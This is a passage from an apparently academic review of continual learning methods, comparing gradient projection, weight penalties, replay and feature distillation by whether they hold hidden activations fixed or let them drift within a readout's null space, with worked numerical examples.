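Si and Qin also tried EWC and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) in the recurrent network, but neither trained reliably enough for a comparison. Their recurrent results therefore cover only replay and naive training, and the ranking of methods they found for images remains untested on these tasks.

Duncker and colleagues had similar trouble with only four tasks, two of which required the opposite answer to the other two. Neither EWC nor synaptic intelligence kept performance high on all of them. The working-memory results of Ehret and colleagues may explain these failures, because many of the cognitive tasks include a delay during which the network has to remember a stimulus. However, Ehret and colleagues also found EWC suitable in many recurrent settings, and Kao and colleagues got a related penalty to work on six cognitive tasks by making it 100 to 1,000 times stronger.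 Si and Qin do not report which penalty strengths they tried, so a better-tuned penalty might have worked.

The digit experiment fills part of this gap by showing that weight-based methods can keep a recurrent network's representations stable, while replay lets them change. It did not include a method like LwF, and none of these studies measured how much a recurrent network's representations change when training constrains only the old outputs.

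### Could noise lower the correlations?

Si and Qin give no noise baseline for their correlations. They do not report a repeated run at a single checkpoint, which would measure the effect of the noise in their recurrent units. They also do not say whether they switched the noise off, or reused the same noise, when they recorded the activity.

A rough calculation gives the size of the problem. The network adds fresh noise at every step of 20 milliseconds, and each unit forgets a fifth of its previous activity per step. At the published settings, a unit without recurrent input would fluctuate with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most about 0.05. If the unit's true response varies over the trial with a standard deviation of $a$, two runs at the same checkpoint would correlate at about

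$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

This value is 0.99 for a strongly modulated unit with $a = 0.5$, so noise has little effect, but it falls to 0.5 for a weakly modulated unit with $a = 0.05$. Recurrent connections could increase or reduce the noise.

Noise would also affect the four measures unequally. The time-course measure weights all units equally, so quiet, noisy units lower it as much as active units raise it. Averaging over the trial cancels most of the noise. Noise alone would therefore tend to give average activity a higher correlation than timing, which is the order Si and Qin found. One could correct for this by dividing the correlation between two checkpoints by the correlation between repeated runs at the same checkpoint. If repeated runs gave a time-course correlation of 0.7, the corrected value would be $0.43/0.7 = 0.61$, and timing would have drifted only slightly more than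 average activity.

The drift itself is much harder to attribute to noise, because the similarity of the full trajectories kept falling as the gap widened. Noise of constant size could cause such a decline only if responses to the old task weakened over training, making the noise larger relative to them.

The digit experiment, unlike the cognitive one, has a control for noise. Its networks also included noise, but under DOWM the similarity was still 1.0 after thirteen further tasks. Any noise in the recordings was therefore too small to lower the score visibly, and is unlikely to explain the fall to 0.27 under replay.

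## Gradient projection: protecting old activations or only old outputs

Some gradient projection methods protect a network's old activations, which rules out drift, while others protect only its old outputs, so the activations can still drift. Two findings that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. In the stroke-digit experiment, the projection method DOWM kept a recurrent network's responses to old digits the same through thirteen further tasks, while van der Veldt and colleagues list projection among the methods that allow drift.

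### Where each constraint acts

Consider one layer that multiplies its input $z$ by weights $W$ to give $a = Wz$, before the nonlinear function. For a single new-task example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta z^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to $a$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the layer's response to an old input $z_o$ by

$$\Delta W z_o = -\eta\,\delta\,(z^\top z_o).$$

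The old response moves in the direction of $\delta$, by an amount that depends on how much the new and old inputs overlap. A method can remove the overlapping part of $z$ so that the old response does not move, or it can change $\delta$ so that the old response moves only in directions that do not affect the old outputs.

The same quantities give the change in an old output $f$. Let $q_\ell$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to $a$ at layer $\ell$. For a small update,

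$$\Delta f \approx \sum_\ell q_\ell^\top\, \Delta W_\ell\, z_{o,\ell}.$$

Protecting activations requires every vector $\Delta W_\ell\, z_{o,\ell}$ to be zero, while protecting the output requires only that the sum be zero. Each layer's response can then change in directions orthogonal to $q_\ell$, and a change in one layer can cancel a change in another.

Protecting old activations imposes many more conditions on the weights than protecting only old outputs. Take a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, and 100 old examples whose inputs to that layer are linearly independent. Fixing the layer's responses to these examples puts 25,600 conditions on its 65,536 weights. Preserving one output score per example puts only 100 conditions on the whole network's weights. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning*, call the activation constraint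 "overly restrictive" and use the looser output constraint instead.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output illustrates the difference. The columns of its first weight matrix are $(2,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and its readout is $(1,1)$. The old input $(1,0)$ gives the code $(2,1)$ and the output 3.

| Change in weights | What it preserves | Old code | Readout | Old output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
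| None | | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Second column becomes (1, 3) | Old activations | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| First column becomes (1, 2) | Old output | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| First column becomes (3, 1), readout becomes (0.5, 1) | Old output, to first order | (3, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 |

The second column of weights multiplies the second input, which is zero for the old example. Changing that column therefore doesn't change the old code, but the new input $(0,1)$ now gives an output of 4 instead of 0. In the third row, the second unit increases by as much as the first decreases. In the last row, the code and the readout both change. Their separate effects on the output, $+1$ and $-1$, cancel, but the product of the two changes lowers the output by 0.5.

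### Holding the activations still

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, introduced orthogonal weight modification (OWM). For each layer, the old inputs form the columns of a matrix $A$, and the method multiplies the input side of every update by

$$P = I - A(A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^\top.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $P$ removes every direction that the old inputs span. A positive $\alpha$ keeps the matrix inverse stable but leaves a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma^2+\alpha)$ of the update in each direction where $A$ has singular value $\sigma$.

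Zeng and colleagues avoid storing old inputs by updating $P$ from the mean input of each batch, which weakens the protection further. If a batch consists of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, its mean is $(1,0)$. The update from this batch then doesn't block weight changes along the second axis, although they would alter the responses to both inputs. Other batches have different means, so $P$ will eventually cover that axis too, but less strongly.

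Gradient projection memory (GPM), from Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, uses a hard cutoff instead. After each task, it passes a sample of training examples through the network and collects each layer's inputs in a matrix $R$. A singular value decomposition then finds the smallest set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $M$, that satisfies

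$$\|MM^\top R\|_F^2 \ge \epsilon\,\|R\|_F^2.$$

The method removes the components of later gradients that lie along the directions stored in $M$, so $\nabla_W L$ becomes $\nabla_W L\,(I - MM^\top)$. Each new task adds its own directions to $M$. For convolutional layers, the same method works on the small image patches that each filter processes.

If $M$ captures the old inputs completely, the old code stays fixed at every layer. The first layer receives the image itself, which does not change, so $(W_1+\Delta W_1)x = W_1x$. The nonlinear function then produces the same activations as before, so the second layer receives its old input, and the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the last hidden one. This holds for updates of any size, and the stored directions never go out of date because the activations that define them stay the same.

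Everything else between the layers must also stay fixed. Saha and colleagues use no biases, keep the batch normalization parameters from the first task, and train with plain gradient descent. An optimizer such as Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which could give a projected update a component along the old inputs again.

In practice $\epsilon$ is below 1, so some change gets through. If $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ stretches any vector, the change in a layer's responses to the sampled inputs satisfies

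$$\|\Delta W R\|_F \le \sqrt{1-\epsilon}\;\|\Delta W\|_2\,\|R\|_F.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.99$, the bound is a tenth of the change that an unprojected update of the same size could cause. With $\epsilon = 0.95$, which Saha and colleagues use for the first layer of a small network trained on digits, it is 22%. Errors also carry over from earlier layers. If those layers shift an old input $z$ by $e$, the response changes by $\Delta W z + (W+\Delta W)e$, and the projection does not limit the $We$ term.

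Saha and colleagues measured $\Delta W z$ for old inputs at each layer and found that its spread around zero shrank as they raised $\epsilon$. This supports the derivation, though the measure includes only changes to a layer's own weights, not errors passed on from earlier layers. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, GPM reached an average accuracy of 72.5% with no measurable forgetting. OWM reached 50.9%, and its accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 30 percentage points. Each task had its own readout, which training on later tasks should not have changed, so OWM's old activations must have moved even though the method aims to keep them fixed. This kind of failure is especially likely in a convolutional network.

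In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) help explain why even small leaks can do damage. They found that nearly 10% of the weight change from unprotected training on a new task lay in the 0.06% of directions to which the old task's loss was most sensitive. Random changes showed no such concentration. They explain this with a derivation for deep linear networks, in which training leaves weight matrices dominated by a few directions. Those matrices push both the inputs $z$ and the gradients $\delta$ of the new task into directions that matter to the old one.

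Methods like GPM act only on $z$. Peng and colleagues add a projection of $\delta$, called backGP, and report that this reduced forgetting by 8.1% and raised final performance by 5.9% on average. If the original methods had fixed the old activations, there would have been no forgetting left to reduce, so they must have let those activations move enough to affect the outputs.

Fixing the code also leaves less room for learning. Once the columns of $M$ span all of a layer's input directions, that layer cannot change. After GPM had learned five unrelated image datasets, 78% of the space was blocked. Zeng and colleagues suggest a larger $\alpha$ or additional layers in that case. In their best-known result, OWM learned 1,000 ImageNet classes one at a time and reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for training on all classes together and 4.3% for unprotected sequential training. But they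 trained only a linear classifier on features from a fixed network, so no hidden code could drift.

New methods still use the activation constraint. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) builds each layer's update from directions in which old inputs have little energy. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) applies the constraint to vision-language models. For each layer, it sums one matrix per task, and the null space of the sum is the set of directions that no old task uses. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) sets the energy threshold at 0.99, as GPM does in most layers of its digit network.

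*Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift. It trains only the last linear layer between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, and tracks how far the tokens for old images move. Because the layer's inputs $h$ never change, the average squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W h\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\,\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]\,\Delta W^\top\big).$$

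A stored matrix of averages is enough to calculate this without keeping any old images. This method fails when the network's lower layers also learn, because $h$ then changes.

### Holding only the outputs still

In orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, treat all the network's weights as one long vector $w$. After task A, they compute the gradient $\nabla f_j(x; w_A^*)$ of each old score, where $w_A^*$ are the weights at the end of the task. They then make every later update $\Delta w$ perpendicular to these gradients, so that

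$$f_j(x; w_A^*+\Delta w) \approx f_j(x; w_A^*) + \nabla f_j(x; w_A^*)^\top \Delta w = f_j(x; w_A^*).$$

This equation allows the hidden activations to change. They can move within the readout's null space, or the readout can change to compensate, because its weights are part of $w$.

To save memory, Farajtabar and colleagues keep only 200 gradients in their digit experiments, and for each example they protect only the correct class's score. If that score stays at 5 while another class's score rises from 1 to 6, the network gives the wrong answer without breaking the constraint. Protecting only the correct class's score still worked slightly better in their tests than protecting every score.

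The approximation is good only near $w_A^*$. Suppose the two-unit network makes the change in the last row of the table in ten equal steps of the hidden code. If the method recalculates the gradients before each step, the old output ends at 2.97. If it keeps the original gradients, the old output ends at 2.5, the same as after one large step. With the original gradients, the error depends on how far the weights move in total, so smaller steps help only if they reduce that distance. Farajtabar and colleagues cannot recalculate the gradients because they assume the old data are no longer available. They found that large learning rates made OGD worse.

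OGD permits drift, but drift makes its stored gradients less accurate, which weakens its protection. The gradient of a score with respect to its own row of the readout is the hidden code $h$, so when $h$ changes, that part of the stored gradient is wrong by the same amount. GPM's stored directions, by contrast, stay valid as long as its protection holds.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime. This regime is an idealization of very wide networks in which the gradients of the outputs stay constant during training. Individual hidden activations also hardly move in this regime, so the guarantee applies to networks with almost no drift. Bennani and colleagues emphasize that these gradients vary in practical networks, which limits how well the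 theory applies.

After five shuffled-pixel digit tasks, a network trained with OGD was 79.5% accurate on the first task and 92.4% accurate on the task it had just learned. Plain gradient descent was 60.6% accurate on the first task. All the tasks were equally hard, so the OGD network had probably forgotten part of the first one. A change in the hidden code of such a network would reflect both drift and forgetting.

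Tan and colleagues deal with outdated gradients by keeping some old examples. Their method, DUET, first trains on the new task without any constraint. It then moves the old and new sets of weights toward each other, each in directions that preserve the loss on its own task. It shortens a step if the space spanned by the gradients has rotated too far, and rejects any step that raises the loss. Preserving the loss is an even weaker condition than preserving the scores, and nothing in the method keeps the old hidden activations from changing.

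### Stable activity in one study, drift in another

DOWM belongs with OWM and GPM. An appendix to *Natural continual learning* shows that DOWM removes old inputs from the update, as OWM does, and also restricts the output side. The input restriction alone is enough to keep a recurrent network's activity unchanged. The earlier argument applies, with time steps in place of layers. A trial starts from the same state and receives the same input, so the unchanged product $Wz$ gives the same next state, and the same holds for every later step. This explains why activity in the digit experiment did not measurably change.

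The extra restriction helps explain why DOWM left less room for later tasks. It blocks changes in directions that the old responses $Wz$ occupy, even for inputs that no old task uses. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and old tasks occupy 50 input directions and 50 output directions. Restricting only the inputs leaves 5,000 of the 10,000 weight directions free, but restricting both inputs and outputs leaves 2,500.

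van der Veldt and colleagues group all these methods under "orthogonal optimization" and describe them as learning in the null space of past tasks. That phrase can mean the null space of old activations, where learning fixes the code, or of old readouts, where it does not. Their evidence for drift comes from an experiment with the second kind. Their entry for projection should therefore be split: methods that protect activations belong with frozen parts of the network, as incompatible with drift except for what leaks through.

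### Readouts that follow and changes that avoid them

The experiment they cite is a conference abstract by Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2024), *Continual learning in artificial neural networks as a computational framework*. It compares two strategies that could explain how a brain keeps its behavior stable while its activity drifts. Either the readout follows the changing code, or the code changes only in ways that don't affect the readout. Anthes and colleagues trained ten networks with each strategy. The networks have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and learn six tasks of five classes each, with a separate readout for each task. The classes come from three datasets of small images, which show handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and clothing.

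The first strategy is Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which keeps training the old readouts along with the hidden layers. The second strategy leaves the old readouts fixed. At each layer, it calculates which activation directions affect the old tasks' outputs and removes them from the new task's gradient. In the notation above, it projects $\delta$, so old activations can change whenever new and old inputs overlap. Anthes and colleagues cite both GPM and OGD for this strategy, but GPM projects $z$ and would have kept the old activations fixed.

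The last hidden layer's activations can change in many directions without affecting the readouts' outputs. The first readout's null space has at least 251 of the layer's 256 dimensions, and the null spaces of all six readouts share at least 226.

Both strategies kept accuracy on the first task stable, unlike training without protection. Three analyses from neuroscience nevertheless found drift in both:

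- **Unit tuning.** Individual units in the last hidden layer changed how strongly they responded to each of the five classes. The most selective units changed most. Part of this may be a selection effect, since even random changes tend to make the most extreme units less extreme.
- **Cross-decoding.** Linear support vector machines trained on the code after one task performed poorly on the code after another, and the result depended on how far apart the two were.
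- **Population correlation.** Responses to the same class became less similar as the gap between tasks grew. The index for this compares random halves of the responses from different times with random halves from the same time, so it accounts for variation within a class.

Under the second strategy, the support vector machines failed even though the network's own fixed readout still worked. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, using any direction that separates them. Suppose two classes have the codes $(3,3)$ and $(1,1)$, and the network's readout separates them by checking whether unit 1 is above 2. The support vector machine uses both units and places its boundary at $h_1+h_2=4$. If unit 2 then changes so that the codes become $(3,0)$ and $(1,4)$, the network still classifies both correctly, but the support vector machine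 misclassifies both.

So if a decoder of brain recordings fails on a later day, that does not show that the brain's own readout would fail or has had to adapt. Anthes and colleagues warn that a decoder that differs from the brain's readout can make drift seem to matter more than it does.

None of the three analyses could reliably tell the strategies apart. Tuning and correlation depend on how much the code changes, whether or not the change affects the readout, and the support vector machine fits its own directions. The strategies also overlap, because LwF lets the readouts change with the code but does not require it. Much of the change in hidden activity in those networks may therefore have fallen in the null space as well. In an artificial network, applying the readout saved after the first task to later activity would show how much of the stability depended on changes in the readout.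 Neuroscientists usually cannot run this test because they do not know how the rest of the brain reads the cells they record.

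## Change the old readout can see and change it cannot

If a task's readout stays fixed, later training can damage that task only by moving its codes in directions the readout uses. *Keep Moving* examines whether methods that prevent forgetting block only this movement, or also block harmless movement in the readout's null space and so make new tasks harder to learn. The paper first appeared as *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023), and its revised version adds an experiment on a deep network.

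### Five methods with frozen readouts

In the first experiment, Anthes and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on all of CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. They compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI), Learning without Forgetting (LwF), replay and gradient episodic memory (GEM). They froze each readout after training on its task, even under replay and LwF.

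GEM comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. It stores examples from each old task, but uses them to check each update instead of training on them directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss on stored examples from old task $k$. If $g \cdot g_k$ is negative, a small step that lowers the new loss will raise the old one. GEM then replaces $g$ with the closest vector that avoids this for every old task:

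$$\min_{\tilde g}\; \tfrac12\|\tilde g - g\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \text{ for all } k.$$

The solution has the form $\tilde g = g + \sum_k v_k g_k$, with every $v_k$ at least zero. Suppose there is one old task, with $g_k = (0,1)$. A new gradient of $(2,1)$ stays unchanged, because a step against it lowers both losses. A new gradient of $(2,-1)$ becomes $(2,0)$. A method that always removed the old task's direction would use $(2,0)$ in both cases and lose the improvement on the old task in the first. GEM also has a setting called memory strength, which adds a constant to each $v_k$. With a strength of 0.5, the second gradient becomes $(2, 0.5)$, and the step lowers the old loss too.

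GEM can therefore improve performance on old tasks while it learns new ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on twenty tasks of rotated digits, with one pass through the data. Accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 percentage points as GEM learned later ones, but fell by 19 points under EWC.

### Accuracy and movement

Anthes and colleagues trained networks with each method at many strengths, varying the penalty, the memory size or GEM's memory strength. They measured stability as accuracy on CIFAR-10 after all eleven tasks, and plasticity as accuracy on the eleventh task. They compared the codes of first-task images before and after the ten later tasks, and split the change into its range and null-space parts. The table shows how the results changed as the strength increased.

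| Method | Stability | Plasticity | Movement in the range | Movement in the null space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, SI and LwF | Rises | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Replay | Rises | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
| GEM | Rises | Stays high | Rises | Rises |

A method can look plastic only because it protects old tasks weakly. To rule this out, Anthes and colleagues chose a setting for each method that gave similarly high stability, about 73.5%. The methods still differed in plasticity and movement, and these differences appeared within the first two CIFAR-100 tasks. Si and Qin did not control for this when they compared methods.

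Comparing methods at equal stability does not equalize the information they have about old tasks. The largest replay buffer could hold 60,000 images, while the ten earlier tasks contain 95,000 training images in total. GEM could store up to 20,000 images per task, more than the 5,000 in each CIFAR-100 task. EWC, SI and LwF stored none. Plenty of old data can be used to identify which changes harm old tasks and allow the rest, so replay and GEM may have kept their plasticity because they had better information.

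Each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds and different divisions of the CIFAR-100 classes into tasks. Three runs are enough to show the large difference between the two groups of methods, but they are weak evidence for ranking methods within a group.

A replication compared only EWC and replay, using larger images and a slim ResNet-18. The paper's main text calls the dataset Mini-ImageNet, but the appendix describes TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, here divided into five tasks of 40. Replay again reached high stability with less loss of plasticity than EWC, and its representations of old tasks changed more. As in the earlier comparison, replay had access to old data that EWC lacked, with buffers of between 1,000 and 50,000 images.

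### Why visible movement can be harmless

Under replay and GEM, first-task codes moved within the range of a frozen readout without hurting accuracy. This is possible because the correct class only needs the highest score. Training on old examples can even cause such movement. For a stored example with code $h$, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the code is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = W^\top(p - y),$$

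where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This gradient is a weighted sum of the readout's rows, so it lies entirely in the range. Take the code $(2,1,0)$ with readout rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the gradient is $(-0.27, 0.27, 0)$. If the code moves one full step against this gradient, it reaches $(2.27, 0.73, 0)$ and the probability of the correct class rises to 0.82. The readout sees all of this movement, and the answer becomes more secure.

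Anthes and colleagues explain the growing movement of first-task codes under GEM in a similar way. GEM's updates tend to lower the loss on old tasks as well as the new one. The first task's gradients point into its readout's range, but the readouts of tasks 2 to 10 lie partly in the first readout's null space, so updates that help those tasks also move first-task codes within that null space.

LwF moves less in the range because it penalizes any departure from the recorded probabilities. Its reduced movement in the null space is harder to explain, since the old outputs do not depend on movement there. Anthes and colleagues suggest that the old readout relies on features from much of the network below, so keeping its outputs stable also keeps many shared weights stable. In their 2024 experiment, LwF could adjust the old readouts, and the codes drifted. That experiment used a different network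 and different tasks, so it does not show how much of the restriction here came from freezing the readouts.

### How a weight penalty restricts the null space

EWC and SI give each weight its own importance, so they cannot account for changes in different weights that cancel out. Suppose an old readout adds two hidden units, and each unit has one adjustable weight that raises its activity directly. The old score is equally sensitive to both weights, so both get an importance of 1. For changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the squared change in the score and the penalty, apart from a constant factor, are

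$$\text{score: } (\delta_1+\delta_2)^2, \qquad \text{penalty: } \delta_1^2+\delta_2^2.$$

Raising one unit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is movement entirely within the null space, so the score does not change. The penalty is 2, the same as for raising both units by 1, which changes the score by 2. This kind of penalty leaves null-space movement unpenalized only when the null space lines up with individual units, such as a unit that the readout ignores.

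As a broader explanation, Anthes and colleagues speculate that either the weight changes are too large for the importance scores to stay accurate, or the scores cover more than the directions that old readouts use.

The first experiment cannot show that the lack of null-space movement caused the loss of plasticity. A stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to their old values, which would reduce movement in the range, movement in the null space and new learning. Anthes and colleagues also list eight possible outcomes, in which stability or plasticity is kept or lost while movement is restricted or free. Their framework rules out only one, a loss of stability while the codes stay still in the range. The other seven all have possible explanations, so the experiment is more useful for describing how the methods behave than for testing why.

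### Setting the two kinds of movement by hand

The second experiment controls the movement directly. The network is linear, with 11 hidden units and no biases, and it learns the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, with a separate readout for each task. Let $G$ be the ordinary gradient update to the hidden layer's weights during the second task, and $W_1$ the frozen readout of the first. The experiment replaces $G$ with $AG$, where

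$$A = \alpha\,CC^\top + \beta\,NN^\top.$$

As before, $C$ and $N$ span the range and null space, here those of $W_1$. For any input $x$, the hidden code changes by $AGx$. Since $W_1N = 0$ and $W_1CC^\top = W_1$, the old scores change by

$$W_1AGx = \alpha\,W_1Gx.$$

The old scores do not depend on the null-space weight $\beta$, so if $\alpha$ is 0, they stay exactly the same on every input, however far the code moves.

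| $\alpha$, $\beta$ | Update to the hidden layer | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Ordinary gradient descent | Accuracy falls | High accuracy |
| 0, 1 | Null-space part only | Scores unchanged | High accuracy |
| 0, 0 | None | Scores unchanged | Lower accuracy |

At $(1,1)$, $A$ is the identity matrix, so this is naive training, and the network partly forgets the first task. At $(0,1)$, the network remembers the first task and still learns the second. The old readout has five rows, so it uses at most five of the 11 dimensions. That leaves at least six for the new readout, which needs no more than five. At $(0,0)$, the hidden layer cannot change, so the new readout can only use features that the network learned for the first five digits, and accuracy on the second task drops.

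Anthes and colleagues tested 33 values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the hidden layer can still move anywhere in the null space, but in steps a tenth as large as with $\beta = 1$. Every run lasted 30 passes through the data, so lower accuracy at a small $\beta$ may partly be due to unfinished learning.

They also ran EWC in this network at 1,000 regularization strengths. It reduced movement in both the range and the null space, and it increased stability only by reducing plasticity. Limited capacity cannot explain this trade-off, because the $(0,1)$ setting learned both tasks in the same 11 units.

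Anthes and colleagues conclude that the linear model causally links changes in activation to stability and plasticity. For stability, the link follows from the algebra and holds exactly. For plasticity, the matrix $A$ acts on the update for every input, so setting $\beta = 0$ freezes the codes for the digits 5–9 as well as those for 0–4. The experiment therefore shows that learning the second task well requires freedom in the null space, but not that the old digits' codes have to change.

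With gradient projection memory or natural continual learning, a network can learn new tasks while its old codes barely change. The 2023 version of the paper therefore overstates the evidence by calling drift, especially in the null space, essential for lifelong adaptation. The results are equally consistent with van der Veldt and colleagues' view that drift is a byproduct of learning.

### Estimating the directions in a deep network

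Because a deep nonlinear network has no single fixed null space, the third experiment estimates the harmful directions from the old task's gradients, separately for each layer's weights. It uses a narrow network with ten convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 64 units, and splits CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each. For each layer, the researchers collect many old-task gradients and find the main directions that together account for 99.9% of their variance. They treat these directions as the range and the remaining ones as the null space.

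As in orthogonal gradient descent, the estimated directions go out of date as the weights move, because the loss surface curves and a once harmless direction may become harmful. Anthes and colleagues therefore recompute the directions every 200 training steps, each time using 20 passes through the old task's training data. Two hundred steps cover about half a pass through the new data, so the procedure processes roughly forty old images for every new one. They intend it as a diagnostic tool, since a practical continual learning method could not rely on this much access to old data.

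The Adam optimizer can move the weights outside the allowed directions even if every gradient lies within them. Anthes and colleagues therefore project both the gradient and the update Adam computes from it onto the allowed directions.

Across three random seeds, the results supported the pattern from the linear network. This is again a direct intervention, but the protection is only approximate. The estimate ignores curvature, misses up to 0.1% of the gradients' variance, and becomes outdated between updates. It also sorts directions of weight change, so it controls the hidden codes only indirectly. The researchers chose a small network partly because they expected unnecessary restrictions to do the most damage there. The same restrictions may do much less damage in a larger network with more spare capacity.

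### Later evidence on weight penalties

The closest support for the idea that weight penalties restrict too much comes from language models. *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports that protecting the weights important to one task constrains the next task's features nearly as much as the first task's. A penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting therefore also blocks new learning. The paper instead proposes penalizing changes in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. This was more selective, with a ratio of unintended to intended constraint of 0.43–0.61. So a penalty on activations can restrict new learning less than a penalty on weights, if it targets the right directions.

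*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) finds that EWC can also protect some weights too little. In the readout, the importance of a weight for class $k$ is proportional to $(p_k - y_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class. For the correct class, this factor is 0.16 if the network is 60% confident but only 0.0001 if it is 99% confident. EWC therefore barely protects the weights that the network uses for its most confident answers. *Keep Moving* froze the old readouts, but the same error $p_k - y_k$ enters the gradients of all earlier layers. Users may have to raise the overall penalty to protect these weights, which would restrict other weights more than necessary.

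Liu and Chang find the opposite fault in memory aware synapses, a related penalty based on the size of the output scores. Suppose the scores for three classes are 3, 0 and −6, and the first class is correct. The third class has a probability of about 0.01%, yet its readout weights get twice the importance of the first class's weights. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection. To fix it, they reverse the sign of every score before computing EWC's importances, and they report that this clearly outperforms the existing penalties. It would only partly fix this example, because the third class would then get nearly all the probability, and its weights would be protected about as strongly as those of the correct class.

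Some of EWC's poor performance may also come from the software. The first experiment in *Keep Moving* used Avalanche, one of the libraries that estimate importances from whole batches, and the linear experiment did the same. In van de Ven's CIFAR-10 comparison, this shortcut lowered final accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, though a harder sequence of tasks could widen that gap. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) also warns that different ways of estimating importance are not interchangeable, so a result for one version of EWC may not hold for another.

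In replay experiments by Deng and colleagues across eight combinations of network and dataset, blocking the early directions lowered new-task accuracy by 6.5 to 21.6 percentage points more than blocking matched random directions. When both penalties had the same strength instead, the gap was 0.4 to 8.3 points, and three of the eight differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiments did not separate the blocked directions into those that affect the old readout and those in its null space, so the results do not show whether blocking null-space directions caused the loss in accuracy.

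## Methods built to limit drift and methods built to correct for it

Many continual learning methods constrain a network's features, usually the activations of its last hidden layer, instead of its weights. The strictest methods keep old features almost unchanged, while the most permissive let them change and then correct the classifier.

Van der Veldt and colleagues use "drift" to mean change that leaves performance intact, but papers on these methods rarely use it that way. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines prototype drift as the distance between the true average of a class's features and an outdated stored average. Other papers use the word for a change in one layer's output, or for the distance the weights have moved. In much of this literature, drift means harmful change, often with falling accuracy, so a method that "reduces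 drift" may only reduce forgetting.

### Holding features near their old values

Feature distillation saves a copy of the network before each new task. During training, every image passes through both the copy and the current network, and the loss includes the distance between the two feature vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FD} = \|h_\theta(x) - h_{old}(x)\|.$$

Si and Qin's anchor works similarly, but it uses only first-task images. Feature distillation usually uses new-task images too, which can be a drawback because the old network has not learned to tell the new classes apart. If the old network gives both cows and horses the code $(1,1,0)$, moving horses to $(1,1,3)$ would separate them but add a penalty of 3 for every horse image.

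Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, tested feature distillation in class-incremental learning with a ResNet-18. Adding it to plain replay lowered final accuracy in all five settings, by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points, though most of these gaps were within the variation between runs. Adding it to DER++, a form of replay that also preserves the old scores on stored images, raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.9 points. On CIFAR-10, centered kernel alignment (CKA) between features from before and after each task was high for both old and new images, so the distillation penalty also limited changes to features that the network needed to change.

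### InTAct: bounding a layer's output within old activation ranges

*InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) limits how much a layer's output can change for inputs in the region that old tasks used. The paper mainly applies this method to prompt-based learning, which freezes a large pre-trained image network and trains only a classifier and some prompts, small sets of vectors that feed into the network's attention layers.

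After each task, InTAct records the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of every activation entering a classifier layer. It then widens the stored ranges to include the new ones. Together the ranges form a box, with lower corner $\underline z$ and upper corner $\overline z$. If later training changes the layer's weights by $\Delta W$ and its biases by $\Delta b$, the output for a fixed input $z$ changes by $\Delta f(z) = \Delta W z + \Delta b$. For each output $i$, the smallest and largest changes anywhere in the box are

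$$\underline\delta_i = \Delta w_i^+\underline z - \Delta w_i^-\overline z + \Delta b_i, \qquad \overline\delta_i = \Delta w_i^+\overline z - \Delta w_i^-\underline z + \Delta b_i,$$

where $\Delta w_i^+$ holds the weight increases and $\Delta w_i^-$ the sizes of the decreases. Suppose two inputs have ranges $[0,2]$ and $[1,3]$, their weights change by $0.1$ and $-0.2$, and the bias rises by 0.3. The output then changes by between $-0.3$ and $0.3$ for every input in the box. InTAct penalizes both extremes:

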